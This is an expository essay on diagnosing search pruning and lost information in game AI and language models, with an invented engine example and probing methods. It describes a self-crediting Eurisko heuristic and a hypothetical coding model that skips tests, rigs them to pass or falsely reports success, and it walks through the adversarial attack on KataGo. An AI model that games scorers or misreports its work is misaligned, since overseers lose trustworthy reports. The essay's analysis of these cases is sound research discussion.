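Researchers can delete a paragraph of reasoning or replace the activations for one square and see how the output changes. For systems in everyday use, they mostly have a record of the system's decisions. The same bad decision can come from an option the system never examined, an option it examined and misjudged, or information it never had. Chess engines are the easiest of these systems to diagnose because programmers wrote their pruning rules and can switch them off.

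### Null-move pruning and zugzwang

Null-move pruning lets a chess program skip branches by relying on the fact that moving is better than passing in nearly every position. With White to move, the program first lets White pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches Black's replies to a reduced depth. If White's score is still at least beta, the score Black can already hold White to elsewhere, a real move should do at least as well. Black would avoid such a position, so the program drops it without trying White's moves.

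*Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) describes the standard version, in which a number R sets how much shallower the search is after a pass. With eight plies left, the search after an ordinary move goes seven plies further, while the search after a pass with R = 2 goes only five. In the best case for alpha-beta, a search two plies shallower has about 1/35 as many leaves. The program skips the test when the side to move is in check, and it never allows two passes in a row.

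The method fails in zugzwang, where every move makes things worse. For example, White might have a king on d6 and a pawn on e7 against a black king on e8. If Black has to move, the only legal move is to f7. White then plays the king to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If White has to move, the game is a draw, because moving the king to e6 leaves Black in stalemate and any other move lets Black take the pawn. A null-move search lets White pass, which the rules forbid, so it scores the drawn position as won. Programs therefore usually avoid null moves in endings where a side has only a king and pawns.

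The assumption fails more often in some games than in others. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs either omit null moves or use them differently.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu fix this by checking the result before relying on it. When the search after a pass indicates that a position can be dropped, their program reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the real moves anyway. It uses ordinary null-move pruning within that smaller search, which limits the extra computation. If no real move reaches beta, the pass was better than every legal move, so the position is a zugzwang, and the program restores the full depth and searches again. In the example, the check would find only draws for White, showing that the win was false.

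They compared the versions on tactical puzzles, searching each set to the same nominal depth with every version.

| Version | Positions searched in 138 puzzles | Puzzles solved | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 11.04 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| R = 2 | 1.89 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
| R = 3 | 0.86 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| R = 3 with verification | 1.45 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

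With R = 2, the program missed 49 of the mates in four, while with R = 1 it missed only one. The versions differed only in their pruning, so the pruning caused the missed wins. Zugzwang explains few of them, since David-Tabibi and Netanyahu left out every position in which a side had only a king and pawns. The main problem was the horizon effect. After a queen sacrifice, for example, Black is a queen ahead. If Black passes and the reduced search stops before the mate, the program counts Black's extra queen and discards the winning line.

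Comparing versions at equal depth also understates the benefit of pruning, because a program in a real game can use the time it saves to search deeper. From 1992 until David-Tabibi and Netanyahu wrote their paper, programs with forward pruning, mostly null-move pruning, won every World Computer Chess Championship. Their version with verification scored 68.5 points out of 100 against the version with R = 2 in 60-minute games.

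### How Stockfish's developers test a change

The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, test a pruning rule by playing games between the engine with the change and the engine without it. They do not require a proof that the rule is sound. The games run on volunteers' computers through a testing system called Fishtest. *Fishtest Mathematics*, a page in Stockfish's documentation, describes the statistical method, a sequential test that stops as soon as the results are clear enough.

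The developers choose a lower and an upper figure for the gain in playing strength. After each batch of games, the test calculates how many times more likely the results would be if the true gain were the upper figure rather than the lower one. If the developers allow a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a change and a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting one, they accept the change when this ratio reaches 19 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A large improvement passes quickly, while a change whose gain lies between the two figures may need a very long test. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, changes are usually tested in short games and then in longer ones.

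With this method, a developer doesn't have to guess what computation is worth, as they would with a length penalty. Both versions play with the same clock, so if a rule saves time, the engine can use that time to search deeper. The game results show whether the trade was worthwhile.

A pruning rule that causes rare errors can still pass testing. Suppose a rule makes the engine 3 Elo points stronger in ordinary positions but turns a win into a draw in one game out of every thousand. The first effect adds about 0.43 percentage points to the engine's average score against an equal opponent, and the second subtracts 0.05, so the rule passes with a net gain of about 2.7 Elo. Detecting the loss on its own would take about two million games, if the score of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.35. A player who uses the engine to study the endings where this happens would see the error often.

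Testing against a near copy also hides errors that both versions share. If both neglect the same kind of sacrifice, neither plays it against the other, and the neglect never affects the score. The result also depends on how much time the engines have. In a forum discussion about an earlier form of the test, Uri Blass argued that strict limits in the short games would reject changes that help mainly in long ones. Zenmastur, in *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, replied by asking how looser limits in the first stage would help a change pass the second.

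### How a low prior delays a move

An AlphaZero-style search has no rule that deletes a move, but it can postpone one for so long that the effect is the same. In each simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result for the move so far, and P is the move's prior probability from the policy network. N counts the simulations that have passed through the position, n counts those that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. It grows slowly while the search tries other moves and shrinks each time the search tries this one.

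Suppose a queen sacrifice has a prior of 0.0001, c is 1.5, and a rival move has a value 0.05 higher than the provisional value of the untried sacrifice. Ignoring the rival's own bonus, the program first tries the sacrifice when

1.5 × 0.0001 × √N > 0.05

so √N must exceed 333, and N must exceed about 111,000. If the rival has a prior of 0.9 and has received nearly all the simulations, including its bonus raises the figure to about 128,000.

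The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the prior. With a prior of 0.001, the search would reach the sacrifice after about 1,100 simulations, and with 0.01, after about 11. The solutions that Leela's network had overridden usually had much higher priors, which helps explain why its search soon recovered most of them.

A single trial may not be enough either. The first trial might stop just after White gives up the queen and return a value no better than the provisional one. The bonus then halves, so the second trial comes after about 444,000 simulations and the third after a million. If the first result is worse than the provisional value, the wait is even longer.

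Training can preserve this neglect, because the policy network learns to match each move's share of the simulations. If the program uses 800 simulations per move during training, the sacrifice receives none and its target probability is zero. Training then lowers its prior further, and the next search is even less likely to try it. This can continue however good the sacrifice is, because the search never evaluates it.

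AlphaZero's training method weakens the loop by adding random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position, so the search sometimes tries an unlikely move. It doesn't add noise further down the search tree, so whether the search considers a sacrifice two or three moves ahead still depends on that move's ordinary prior. The value network can also learn from games in which an opponent plays the unlikely move, but in self-play the opponent has the same priors.

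### AlphaGo's loss in game 4

DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, combined policy and value networks with Monte Carlo tree search. In March 2016, it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, reported the result in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). In the fourth game, Lee's unexpected 78th move changed the course of play, and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

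WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's account from the same day. AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

A low prior may have contributed. In the forum post *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalls an interview in which Hassabis said AlphaGo had given move 78 a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude inferred that few of the earlier simulations had included the move. This fits the calculation above, though the figure is second-hand and AlphaGo's search used its own constants.

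But a low prior for move 78 can only explain why AlphaGo had not searched it in depth beforehand. Once Lee had played the move, every new simulation started from the position after it, so its prior no longer mattered and cannot explain the mistake at move 79. AlphaGo may have given too low a prior to the correct reply or to a later move, or its value network may have misjudged the positions that followed. The estimate stayed high for eight moves after the mistake, which suggests an error of evaluation, but a search that missed the critical line could also have kept it high.

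Pruning is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the loss. The news site beSUCCESS quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that it is hard to predict where a program that improves through self-play will have gaps in its knowledge. Aja Huang, another team member, said in June 2016 that a corrected version answered move 78 properly. A successful repair does not show what the original fault was unless the developers also describe which part they changed.

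### The cyclic attack on KataGo

A more systematic failure appeared in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but had no access to its weights.

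Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it is not a strong Go player. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

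More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games to Wang and colleagues' adversary. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one simulation of its search. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the retrained program. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training the adversary and training KataGo against it.

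| KataGo version | Visits per move | Wins for a newly trained cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows show that each defence protected KataGo better against the attacks it had trained on than against new ones. They do not measure a steady trend, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the visit counts differ. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program.

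Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have had trouble recognising a shape as large as a ring. The transformer version also lost to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional design cannot be the sole cause. They suspect self-play, because playing against an identical opponent does little to make the program explore such positions, but they did not test this.

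Nobody has shown that pruning is the cause. The confident estimates suggest that the network misjudges rings of stones even when they are on the board. When Wang and colleagues compared a cyclic position with one that differed by a single stone, the activations diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26, and training on cyclic positions had changed the same channels. This points to a fault in how the network represents or evaluates rings.

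A search with many visits can still neglect some branches. With the constants used above, a move with a prior of 0.00001 would not be tried until about 11 million simulations, more than the largest search in these tests. Positions further down the tree receive only a fraction of the search's simulations. The network's poor evaluation and poor priors could also have the same cause, since both depend on the same internal features.

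KataGo shows how an opponent can make a rare case common. Rings of this kind were presumably so unusual in self-play that misjudging them made little difference to the training score. Once people knew about the weakness, they could produce a ring in almost every game. The weakness need not have come from saving computation, since having too few training examples can also cause such errors.

### Chess networks that play without search

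Some recent chess programs leave out explicit search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish to score every legal move in positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained transformers to predict the scores. The largest, with 270 million weights, plays the legal move with the best predicted score. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2895, about grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

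Search still makes a large difference, even in ordinary chess. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's rating rose from 2292 with its policy network alone to 2858 with 400 simulations per move, and AlphaZero's rose from 1777 to 2470.

The networks without search play worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. The smallest model from Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 against other programs in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar positions explain the difference. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the 515-point gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the model plays.

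*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained a network with about 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's preferred move, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating relative to the tournament average fell from 88 to −110, although it still played legal moves 99.36% of the time.

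The same network did about equally well in both games against the people and programs on Lichess, with ratings of 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, whereas people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they may lose as much strength in Chess960 as the network does.

These results do not establish that pruning caused the weakness. The networks have no explicit search tree to prune because their designers deliberately left out search altogether. Their learned heuristics may also fit standard positions better. To separate this explanation from the lack of search, researchers could give one network the same amount of search in standard chess and Chess960. If the gap in Chess960 closed, the missing search would account for it in practice, even if unfamiliar positions had created the need for search.

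One weakness of these networks does have a known cause, which is that their input contains only the current position, without the earlier moves. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the networks cannot detect when a move will produce the third occurrence. Opponents can therefore easily draw a game that the network is winning. Shannon's encoding similarly left out castling rights.

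### Eurisko, a program that revised its own heuristics

In the game engines, people choose the pruning rules or a fixed training process shapes them. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, could inspect and rewrite its own heuristics while it ran. It stored each heuristic as a record with separate entries for conditions, actions, past performance and worth on a scale up to 1,000 (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). It stored mathematical concepts and designs in the same format, so a heuristic for improving concepts could also improve heuristics.

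In one run, Eurisko generalised a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change, such as one against replacing "and" with "or". Because most of these rules were probably too broad, Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results.

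As part of what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to remove, which ended the problem.

Eurisko came close to discarding much of what it had learned, and Lenat credits luck for the outcome. If it had removed the machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have deleted half of the others before reaching this rule. But Lenat tells the story in three sentences and gives no log or count of what Eurisko removed. He does not connect the rule with any attempt to save computation, so the story is evidence that a program with this kind of access can propose such a rule, but not that pressure for efficiency produces one.

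A less famous episode is closer to a learned shortcut. Lenat gave Eurisko a heuristic for replacing one function with another that could often do the same job with fewer resources. In Lisp, his programming language, EQUAL tests whether two expressions have the same content, while the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object in memory. Two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code, and Lenat reports that most changes of this kind were "downright bugs", though a few were improvements.

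Eurisko also found a sound way to use EQ, which was to try the quick test first and run EQUAL only if that failed. Two expressions that are EQ are always EQUAL, so this cannot change the answer, and it saved time because of a flaw in that version of Lisp. The unsound version dropped EQUAL altogether, much as a chess engine might never examine a queen sacrifice instead of examining it last. The documented reason for dropping it is the preference for functions that take less computation. Eurisko eventually formed a category for functions that were fast but dangerous.

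Eurisko's ratings also depended on the conditions in which it tested ideas. Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a war game, and the fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982. In simulated battles, Eurisko learned that enough armour made a ship invulnerable to energy guns. Nearly all the simulated ships then carried that armour, so the rating of energy guns fell. That low rating would be misleading against opponents without armour. After the rules changed, Eurisko's own fleet for 1982 consisted mostly of unarmoured ships.

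Lenat and Eurisko both influenced which heuristics survived. During the fleet design work, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning and the program 40%. The surviving heuristics therefore cannot show what Eurisko would have kept by itself.

### Skipped checks and exploited scores in reasoning models

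Replacing EQUAL with EQ left out part of a computation. Eurisko also created a heuristic, H59, that raised its own score without improving any computation. Its worth rose almost to the highest possible value. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put a small part of the code where they couldn't modify it.

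The same distinction applies to a language model that writes code. Suppose a user asks it to fix a bug and run the tests. If the model skips the tests to save tokens, it has omitted a check. If it changes the tests so that they always pass, it has exploited the scorer, which may take more computation than an honest fix. A model that skips the tests and then claims that they passed has done both if the claim earns it a better score.

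These behaviours can have separate causes in training. Suppose running the tests raises the share of correct repairs from 90% to 95%, and the model reports honestly when a test fails. The scorer does not check whether the tests ran. It accepts every correct repair, and it accepts half of the wrong ones if the response claims that the tests passed. With no length penalty, running the tests earns an average of 0.95. Skipping them and claiming success earns 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, which is also 0.95. Any length penalty then favours the false claim, but removing the penalty would still give the model no reason to run the tests, so the developer would have to change the scorer.

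A log of the model's actions can settle part of the question, because the model has to call an outside program to run a test, and the log records the call. If no call is recorded, the model's claim to have run the test is false. Checking a sum or rereading an argument leaves no entry in the log, and the model may do either without writing anything down. Even when the model writes its reasoning down, outsiders often cannot read the full text, as with many of the models in the four-in-a-row tournament.

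Automatic choice of reasoning effort is another possible cause. A service might send each question to either a quick mode or a careful one. If 5% of questions are hard and the service correctly identifies 90% of them, then one question in 200 is hard but receives a quick answer. The model might have made every necessary check in careful mode. A user who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell whether training removed the checks, the service used the wrong mode, or the model ran out of tokens.

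Reports from users and evaluators can therefore show that a deployed model skipped a check or made a false claim, and how often this happened in the cases they examined, but not that a length penalty caused it. Showing that would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the penalty, as in the experiments on shorter reasoning, with the mode and the token limit held fixed. People outside the developer usually have access only to the finished system.

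## How to detect a shortcut that has removed needed information

A developer who has both a system and a slower version of it can learn more than an outsider who sees only the system's answers. The developer can run a series of tests, in order, to tell a harmless shortcut from a harmful one and to help find the cause of the harm.

This section uses an invented chess program, Brisk, as its example throughout. Brisk's first stage, a network, encodes the position, including the right to castle, as a list of numbers. Its second stage searches from those numbers with a learned model, as MuZero does, and chooses a move without using the board again. The developers have trained a new version with a penalty on computation. It uses half as much computation as the old version, and they want to know whether it has lost any information it needs.

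### Compare the system with a slower reference

The developers run both versions on the same 10,000 positions. They count a move as right if a much slower engine finds that it keeps the best available result. The old version gets 8,000 positions right and the new one 7,910. They choose different moves in 900 positions, but in 600 of these the moves are equally good. Of the other 300, only the old version is right in 195 and only the new one in 105.

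Testing both versions on the same positions makes this small difference detectable. The gap of 0.9 percentage points has a standard error of √300/10,000, or 0.17 points. If each version had played a separate random sample of 10,000 positions, the standard error would have been 0.57 points, and the gap could easily have been due to chance.

A count of disagreements does not measure how many points they lose. Suppose every error turns a win into a draw, which loses half a point. The new version then loses 90 × 0.5/10,000 = 0.0045 points per position. If the computation it saves is worth 0.006 points per position, the saving looks larger than the loss.

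This comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions and the slower engine share, and the slower engine can itself be wrong. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Stockfish a composed position, Plaskett's puzzle, in which White wins by starting with a knight check. After 77 seconds, at a nominal depth of 30 plies, Stockfish judged that White was losing and left the winning move out of its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked the move first and gave White a 91% chance of winning. A developer who relied on the 77-second result would have marked the right move as a mistake.

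Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to heuristics that search moves less deeply when they seem unpromising. The solution includes a knight sacrifice, which Stockfish probably examined late because other moves leave White with more material. A reference that uses the same heuristics as the tested system may therefore miss the same moves.

An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces, so it gives an exact reference for those positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tablebases to measure human mistakes because ordinary engines give no absolute guarantee of correctness in most positions. However, standard tablebases assume that neither side can still castle, so they would be a poor reference for testing whether Brisk uses castling rights.

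If no reference is good enough, a developer can compare the system's answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a board without pawns or castling rights and its rotation or mirror image. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. In each such case at least one of the evaluations must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if Brisk ignores castling rights in a position, it will probably ignore them in the mirror image too, and the two evaluations will match.

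### Test rare cases separately

Brisk's developers next sort the 10,000 positions by features such as checks, sacrifices and castling. In 200 of them, castling is the only right move. The old version finds it in 80% of these positions and the new version in 35%. In the other 9,800, both versions are right 80% of the time. The overall drop is therefore

0.02 × (80 − 35) = 0.9 percentage points

In the castling positions, the new version loses an average of 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 points. This loss outweighs the saving of 0.006 points per position once castling positions make up more than 0.006/0.225 = 2.7% of the total. They make up 2% of the test set, so a slight change in openings or opponents could turn the saving into a net loss.

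Sorting the results in many ways also produces false alarms, as happened with the image classes in the weight-pruning experiments, so the developers should confirm the castling result on new positions. Testing each version on about 20 castling positions would give them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 35%. Detecting the overall fall from 80% to 79.1% as reliably would take about 31,000 random positions for each version, if the two samples were separate.

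A failure that nobody suspects is harder to find because the developer cannot collect cases of it in advance. If the system fails in a fraction f of cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A test of 1,000 random cases has only a 63% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 cases (ln 0.05/ln 0.999). The large inconsistencies in Leela's evaluations were about this rare, so a test of 1,000 random positions would have had a 41% chance of finding none.

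If 3,000 random cases contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. This applies only to cases drawn in the same way, and only if the developer can recognise a failure. One failure is enough to prove that the problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

A targeted search finds failures faster than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that have produced the largest inconsistencies so far, and found up to nine times as many failures. Such a search, like the adversary that defeated KataGo, produces examples of a weakness but doesn't measure how often the weakness matters in ordinary use.

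### Build pairs that differ only in the suspect information

The new version's castling errors could have other causes. Castling positions may be unusually complicated, for example, or the new version may have become worse at defending its king. To isolate the effect of the castling right, the developers build 100 pairs of positions. Each pair consists of a position in which castling is the only winning move and the same position without the right to castle. The rook ending described earlier makes one such pair, since White should castle if it can and otherwise play the rook to d1.

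A pair of positions counts as correct only if the system chooses the correct move in both. A system that ignores the castling right gives the same answer twice, so it gets no pairs correct, although it could get half of the individual positions correct. A system that guesses at random between the two correct moves for each position gets 25% of the pairs correct.

Brisk never makes an illegal move, because the program removes illegal moves at the end. The developers therefore compare the moves that the second stage ranks highest before this step. The old version gets 74 pairs right, and the new version gets only one. In 34 pairs, the new version ranks castling first in both positions, and in 65 it ranks a different move first in both. The right to castle therefore has almost no effect on the new version's choice in these positions.

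The same method works for language. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) tested BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the right word is "locks" rather than "lock". Replacing "boy" with "boys" changes the answer to "lock", while replacing "keys" with "key" should not change it. Pairs of the second kind are a useful control because a system that changes its answer on them is responding to the wrong noun.

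Constructed pairs may not resemble any input from normal use, and a careless edit can change more than one thing. If the developers had removed the castling right by moving the rook, any change in Brisk's answer could have come from the rook's new square. Even a well-made pair cannot show whether the information is missing from the representation or present but unused.

### Restore the information or allow more computation

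Restoring the information and adding computation need separate trials, because if both were done at once, success would not show which had been missing. Brisk's developers first let the new version search 100 times as many positions, which raises its score from 1 to 3 of the 100 pairs. They then supply the castling right directly to the second stage and retrain that stage. This version gets 72 pairs of new positions right, close to the old version's 74.

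More search helps so little because Brisk searches from its own encoding. If its search used the actual rules of chess, as AlphaZero's does, the list of legal moves would show whether White could castle. Extra search would then supply the missing information as well as more computation, and the developers could mistake lost information for a search that was too short.

The developers supply the castling right in every training position, including those where it does not matter. If they supplied it only where castling wins, its presence would give away the answer. A similar mistake is easy to make when testing a language model. Restoring a deleted step to the model's written reasoning may bring back the right answer, but if that step contains the answer, this is weak evidence that the deletion removed needed information.

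If extra computation restores performance without supplying new information, the problem was a shortage of computation. A failure to restore performance is harder to interpret, because the extra computation may have gone mostly to the wrong branch. Maharaj and colleagues also gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, and it missed the forced mate after examining 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of them on a different first move and 7.4% on the right one. After the researchers played the right first move for it, Leela found the mate within 5.5 million positions.

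In other positions, a little search is enough. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position where Leela's search switched to the winning move after 11 simulations and found the forced mate after 15.

A developer should also check that the system used the extra search it was allowed. Sandmann and colleagues explain that, in ordinary play, Leela stops searching early once no other move can overtake the most visited one. A higher limit may therefore change nothing. Extra search can also reduce errors without removing them. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much search, its inconsistencies became 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

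Brisk's result with the restored castling right has two possible explanations. The second stage may have needed information that the first stage had erased, or the retraining may have taught the second stage to use information it was already receiving.

### Find out whether the information is still decodable

The developers can separate these explanations by training a probe to recover the castling right from the first stage's output. The probe is right on 96% of ordinary positions. This is weak evidence, because a player whose king or rook has left its starting square usually cannot castle, so a probe could get most positions right from the placement of the pieces. The two boards in each pair have the same pieces on the same squares, so placement cannot help the probe there. It is still right on 93% of paired positions that it did not see in training, so the information has survived the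 first stage.

A probe may succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal numbers of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. The accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task, which they call selectivity, indicates how far a probe depends on information that is easy to read from ELMo's internal numbers.

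| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more powerful probe is hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is less informative about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, for example, but in a control task it always has the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

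Another control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could partly classify film reviews as positive or negative from a version of BERT with random weights.

How much this problem matters depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Castling rights are part of Brisk's input, so even a random network might pass them on, and the developers only need to know whether they are still there. If the probe is meant to detect something Brisk should have worked out, such as the mate that follows a queen sacrifice, the probe may be solving the puzzle itself.

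### Usable information

When a probe fails, the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed prediction methods. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X is

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

where f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the true value y after receiving x, and inf selects the lowest average that the methods in V can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with receiving nothing, written ∅:

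I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is the ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a representation contains two numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and White can castle exactly when they differ. A linear probe adds the numbers with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. Its best option by this measure is to give each answer a probability of one half, so it gets 0 bits of usable information. A probe with a hidden layer can test whether the numbers differ, so it gets the full 1 bit. For Brisk, a probe that gives its answer a probability of 0.93 each time and is right in 93% of paired positions gets about 0.63 of the available 1 bit.

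Computation can increase usable information, but it cannot restore what an earlier stage has erased. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original but is of little use to a reader until someone decrypts it. The most relevant V for a diagnosis is therefore the set of methods that the rest of the system could learn to apply.

A failed linear probe shows only that the information is not linearly usable where the developer looked. The information could still be elsewhere in the network or in a nonlinear form, a limit that *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges in its own probing results. To prove erasure, the developer needs stronger evidence, such as Brisk's first stage producing exactly the same numbers for both positions in a pair.

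### Find out whether the information affects the output

Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on the answer. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that removes a property from a network's internal numbers and measures how well the network then performs its original task. In BERT, a probe could identify the first word of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.00% to 94.21%.

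The finding that BERT did not use this information applies only to one layer and one kind of task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing the same kind of information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

Removing information can also break unrelated functions. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by removing the same number of randomly chosen directions from the representation, and by giving the correct labels back to see whether performance recovered. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with the original removal method and two more precise ones. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%. The figures in brackets are for random removal.

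| Information removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

The original method appeared to show that grammatical relations were essential, but removing random directions did even more damage. The method removed 779 directions from a representation with 768 numbers per word, so little of the representation could have remained. The newer methods removed 41 directions, and the loss was 7 to 15 points instead of 85. These results still support the view that BERT uses grammatical relations.

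Replacing information is usually safer than deleting it. Canby and colleagues score an intervention on completeness, meaning how thoroughly it changes the chosen property, and selectivity, which in their work means how little it changes other properties. They combine the two scores as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. In tests on BERT, no method was reliable at every layer, and methods that deleted a property were far less reliable than those that changed its value. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports better scores for a newer method on two other language models. But these scores come from additional probes, so they share some of probing's weaknesses.

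An intervention can also wrongly suggest that a network does not use some information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but removing the directions that encoded it had almost no effect. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Further experiments indicated that the apparently unused directions help determine where this link points. A network may also contain several routes to the same answer, so blocking one has no effect while another remains. Developers can test for this by blocking several at once.

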